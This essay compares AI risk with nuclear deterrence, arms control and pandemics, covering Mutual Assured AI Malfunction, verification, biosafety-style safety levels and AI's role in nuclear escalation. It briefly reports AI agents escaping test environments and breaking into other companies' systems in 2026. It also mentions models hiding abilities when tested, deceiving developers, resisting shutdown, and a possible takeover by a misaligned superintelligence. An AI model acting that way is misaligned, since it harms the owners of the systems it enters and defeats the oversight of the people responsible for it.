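The most important difference is that a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. In the 2026 break-ins, AI agents took harmful steps that nobody had asked for. A capable enough system could cause a catastrophe that no leader had decided on. Nuclear safeguards only have to stop people, but safeguards on AI would have to work against the system itself as well as against thieves and reckless owners.

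### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two rivals can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither can gain by striking first. This requires weapons that would survive the attack, such as missiles on submarines.

Imagine two countries with 1,000 warheads each. A surprise attack by one destroys 95% of the other's, but the remaining 50 could still destroy 50 cities, so the attack would be suicidal. Now give the attacker a missile defence that stops 90% of those 50. Only five get through, and a reckless leader might accept that. A defensive system can therefore make war more likely, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. (The United States withdrew in 2002.)

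Extra warheads add little deterrence once a country can retaliate. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many. According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to tolerate being that far behind in AI, because they tend to think one side will win the race outright. If the leaders are right, there is no AI equivalent of having enough warheads, and rivals have less reason to stop.

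MAD also depends on leaders who want to survive and on warning systems that work. It may have helped prevent nuclear war, but luck helped too. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adapts the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction to AI, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's head of AI.

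Their argument is that a country racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it succeeds in controlling it. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to try. The sabotage could become more severe in stages:

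1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers, because data centres are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it.

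They also borrow ways of keeping deterrence stable. Countries could agree not to fortify data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences. They could also build the centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not hit a city. Inspections would help rivals tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets.

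MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a country under MAIM has to act beforehand, because it might be unable to retaliate once a rival had a superintelligence. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent, and their record is discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb.

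Attacks on weaker countries have not been reliable either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. Yet Perry World House reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had not succeeded by late 2026. AI projects might be easier to sabotage, because a training run can go wrong for many innocent reasons and its owners might never suspect an attack. But an equally powerful rival could retaliate.

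### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works even if only a small share of a country's weapons survive an attack, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fails if rivals don't stop every dangerous project. If rivals have an 80% chance of finding and stopping each of three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49% (1 − 0.8³).

Spies could also mistake harmless training runs for dangerous ones. Suppose companies and governments carry out 50 very large training runs in a year, and only one is a bid for dominance. If spies have a 90% chance of recognising that one and wrongly suspect 10% of the others, they will suspect about five innocent runs for every dangerous one. A country that sabotaged every suspicious project would therefore mostly attack innocent ones, but waiting for certainty might leave it too late to act.

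*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence also requires red lines that both sides understand and can monitor. A missile launch is an obvious line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. But AI can take over research gradually, so a rival that saw the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic could reasonably think it far too early to attack, or nearly too late.

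*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related difficulty that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't see a training run as a threat, and will see an attack on a data centre as an unprovoked act of war. According to the essay, such deterrence is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and methods will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find.

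Destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and even sabotage has usually taken place in wartime. Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would probably make physical attacks unnecessary. A single cyberattack may work, but a determined government could repair the damage and improve its security. The attacker would then have to give up or do something more violent. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war, so this objection doesn't show that MAIM is worse than no deterrence.

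Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a warning than as a plan. It gives governments good reason to expect that an open attempt at dominance will provoke their rivals, but much less reason to expect that sabotage will reliably stop the attempt or stay limited to computers.

### What arms control achieved

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every dangerous atomic plant, and no country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

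Hendrycks and colleagues say that an international consortium for building AI would resemble the Baruch Plan, and that policymakers have shown little interest in such a consortium. It would face the same timing problem as the plan, because the leading country would have to give up an advantage, its rival would have to admit foreign inspectors, and neither would want to go first.

Later agreements were less ambitious and worked better. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the recognised nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Alliances, cost and political pressure, as well as the treaty, discouraged countries from building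 one.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency detected several violations and helped reverse most of them. Afina and Lewis name two failures, North Korea and Iraq in the late 1980s. In Iraq, inspectors visited the sites the government had declared while secret work went on elsewhere. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

Verification has always involved politics as well as technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. If there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding any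 particular secret test, and seven would have a 14% chance. The two sides had to decide how much doubt they could accept, and they eventually banned tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have required inspections.

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the chips' records. Each side would have warning of what the other was doing, but the agreement would not limit how capable either side's AI could become. The evidence that reassures a rival can also reveal secrets, and better AI would help the rival extract more of them. Daley adds that the leading country would have no reason to take part if it expected its lead to become permanent. Some nuclear treaties relied on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, a condition that may never exist with AI.

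Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, far more than the numbers the two sides argued over in 1963. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal among the main obstacles to extending it. That May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

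The record of nuclear arms control is still better than these failures suggest. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. This reduction is strong evidence that bitter rivals can agree to limit weapons they can count, but only weak evidence that they could limit software.

Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend limiting what countries do with AI more than which systems they have. Their model is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships behaved near each other and promised to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could give similar notice of serious AI incidents or very large training runs. Such notice would have been useful after the Medicare breach. Their other precedent, a 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, is less encouraging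 because American officials accused China of breaking it within a few years.

### Proof before control

Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after everyone had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Afina and Lewis contrast this "known, quantifiable" danger with AI, for which they found no hard scientific evidence of existential risk in 2023. The difference is real, but they exaggerate it. People learned from Hiroshima that one bomb could destroy a city, but not that a nuclear war could end humanity. Afina and Lewis also cite a calculation that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could make the world uninhabitable, but in Xia and colleagues' model, about a billion people survive a war fought with 4,400 weapons.

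Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons, but international control did not follow quickly. The Baruch Plan, which proposed such control, failed within a year and a half. The superpowers set up a direct communications link and signed their first test-ban treaty in 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded. A frightening near miss may therefore encourage cooperation as much as a disaster does.

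Several kinds of event might persuade governments about AI:

- **An experiment.** Researchers could show that a system deceives its developers and resists shutdown in a controlled test. Sceptics could reply that the test was artificial.
- **A near miss.** The 2026 break-ins showed that agents can get out of test environments and into real systems. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, describes the response, which included a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development.
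- **A disaster that people survive.** An AI system might kill thousands of people. This would be the closest match to Hiroshima, but nobody should plan to wait for it.
- **A great achievement.** The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 showed that AI can help to solve a problem that had long defeated experts. It is good evidence of ability and almost no evidence of danger.

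Any of these could make particular steps in the argument more or less believable, but none would prove that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A survivable event might even mislead people, if they prepared for a repeat of it and neglected the risk from a more capable system.

Some treaties did come before any disaster. Countries agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers. Both agreements were fairly easy to accept because armed forces could manage without these weapons. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative to do something similar for AI, before "today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". This initiative faces a harder task because governments and companies expect to gain far more from AI than anyone expected from blinding lasers.

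### What the pandemic comparison adds

An AI system that copies itself resembles a disease more than a bomb, because a disease can spread without anyone deciding to spread it, often through people who may not know they carry it. The closest existing cases are computer worms, which have spread around the world within hours. An advanced AI model is harder to spread than a worm because it needs expensive chips to run. But it could be harder to eliminate than a biological virus, which changes only by mutation, because an AI system might study the people trying to remove it and change its plans.

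AI also resembles dangerous pathogens in that accidents can happen during laboratory work. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the disease killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in a building in Birmingham, England, that housed a smallpox laboratory. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Similarly, the Claude models that broke into other companies' systems did so during tests, because of a configuration error. Rules that apply only when a company sells a product would not cover either kind of accident.

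Early action is valuable against a harm that keeps doubling. If infections double every three days, a month's delay makes an outbreak about a thousand times larger. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that if the United States had introduced its COVID-19 restrictions one week earlier, about half the deaths reported by early May 2020 would not have happened. But the visible harm was still small when action would have helped most.

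The length of tasks that AI models can do has also been doubling, fast enough to grow about a hundredfold in two years by METR's latest estimate. This growth is a good reason to prepare early, but task length measures ability rather than harm. In a pandemic, deaths tend to follow infections, but nobody has shown that the damage AI does grows at the same rate as task length.

Early action can also be a mistake. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when some recipients developed a rare paralysis. Health officials could at least compare the outbreak with earlier influenza pandemics, whereas superintelligence has no precedent.

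### Biosafety levels and AI safety levels

Laboratories that study microbes follow four biosafety levels. At level 1, scientists work with harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella, and level 3 covers serious diseases that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, scientists often wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Because precautions increase with the danger, strict rules for Ebola don't prevent a school from growing yeast.

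In 2023 Anthropic adopted a similar scheme of AI Safety Levels, in which more capable models require stronger security and safeguards. It first applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon. The idea is sensible to borrow because a company only has to decide in advance which abilities would call for which precautions, without estimating the probability of extinction.

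Ordinary microbiology is a poor comparison for training a new model, because scientists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they bring it into the laboratory, whereas developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. A model that detects a test might also hide some of its abilities. Gain-of-function research is a better comparison, because scientists alter a microbe in ways that may make it more dangerous, without knowing exactly what the result will be. Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI companies carry out similarly strict risk assessments in secure facilities before they release advanced systems.

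The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer model for AI than nuclear treaties are. In biology, as in AI, the same skills and equipment can be used for good and bad purposes, so a banned project can look much like a permitted one. But the convention has been less successful than nuclear treaties. It has no agency to carry out inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme, including the Sverdlovsk plant, after joining it.

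### The nuclear winter alternative

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*Today's AI Threat*, 2024), propose comparing AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. They think comparing AI to a sudden, total disaster encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. They see AI as more like a disturbance that spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Their examples include disinformation, political polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of what is real.

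The comparison with nuclear weapons fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis well. In both cases, most of the damage comes from successive failures, and people far from the original event may suffer badly. Countries with no advanced AI companies would therefore have as much reason to join negotiations as countries with no nuclear weapons.

Nuclear winter also weakens the case for a first strike. An attacker could destroy all its enemy's weapons and still starve when its own harvests failed. Similarly, a country could win the race to superintelligence and then lose control of what it had built. A government that believed this would have a reason for restraint even if no rival could sabotage its project.

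Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's comparison with nuclear winter is a better image for one kind of AI danger, but not for all of them. Nuclear winter would begin with an obvious war, whereas AI's damage to a society may have no clear starting point. Soot also falls out of the atmosphere within years, while a political system that no longer depends on its citizens might last indefinitely. The comparison is weakest for a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, because soot has no goals and doesn't respond to attempts to clear it.

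### How AI could help to cause a nuclear war

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it were nothing like a nuclear weapon. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could contribute to one by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. In a book chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) explained that human thinking relies mostly on fast, intuitive reactions, which may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons.

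More information can make good decisions harder. If analysts use AI to produce 1,000 reports a day instead of 100, and 1% are false either way, the number of false reports rises from one to ten a day, and the same staff have a tenth as much time to check each report.

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, people across the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly made plans to intercept the ship. The report was false, and an analyst had used a language model to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) and Biddle's account of that story. Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the interception to start a war, the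 war to become nuclear and the nuclear war to kill everyone, and each of these steps is uncertain. But the case shows that a language model can mislead people who control weapons even if it has no bad intentions or unusual abilities.

AI Frontiers considers it unlikely that an AI will decide to launch nuclear missiles itself, as usually happens in films, because leaders don't want to hand over the most important decision they could ever make. American law calls for a human to remain involved, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending that agreement to all nuclear-armed countries.

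AI Frontiers is probably right about most leaders, but the Soviet Union did build Perimeter, a partly automatic system to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leadership. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Some governments may be tempted to automate if it makes their threats more believable.

The same commentary in AI Frontiers mentions a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This is poor evidence about real wars, since no government has let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* describes a flaw in the simulation. It included random accidents to test how the models would cope, but the accidents only ever made a crisis worse.

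A more realistic danger is that leaders would have less time to confirm that an attack is under way and decide how to respond. They have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes. AI helps new hypersonic weapons steer around sensors and defences, so radar detects them later, and AI Frontiers estimates that this could cut the time to less than ten minutes. Petrov's judgment in 1983 would have been harder to make if he had been rushed.

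AI could also weaken MAD by finding weapons that are meant to stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "transparent ocean" in which a country could track its rival's submarines. In the example of two countries with 1,000 warheads each, better tracking might raise the share destroyed in a surprise attack from 95% to 99.5%, leaving five warheads instead of 50. Fear of such tracking could be dangerous even if the technology didn't work, because a country that expected to lose its weapons might build more or prepare to launch them sooner.

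Daryl Kimball argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions is necessary but not enough. People under stress tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgment, and a president who chooses from a list of options written by an algorithm may never see the best one. Governments have not agreed on what human control means in practice. Kimball wants them to make a binding commitment to it, add automatic "firebreaks" that block AI actions leading towards nuclear use, and stop planning for immediate retaliation.

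These measures would be worth taking even if superintelligence were impossible, but they would do little to stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control. They might also be easier to negotiate than limits on AI in general. Perry World House hopes concern about AI will restart talks on reducing nuclear risk. It reasons that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement reached now could still shape how they use it.
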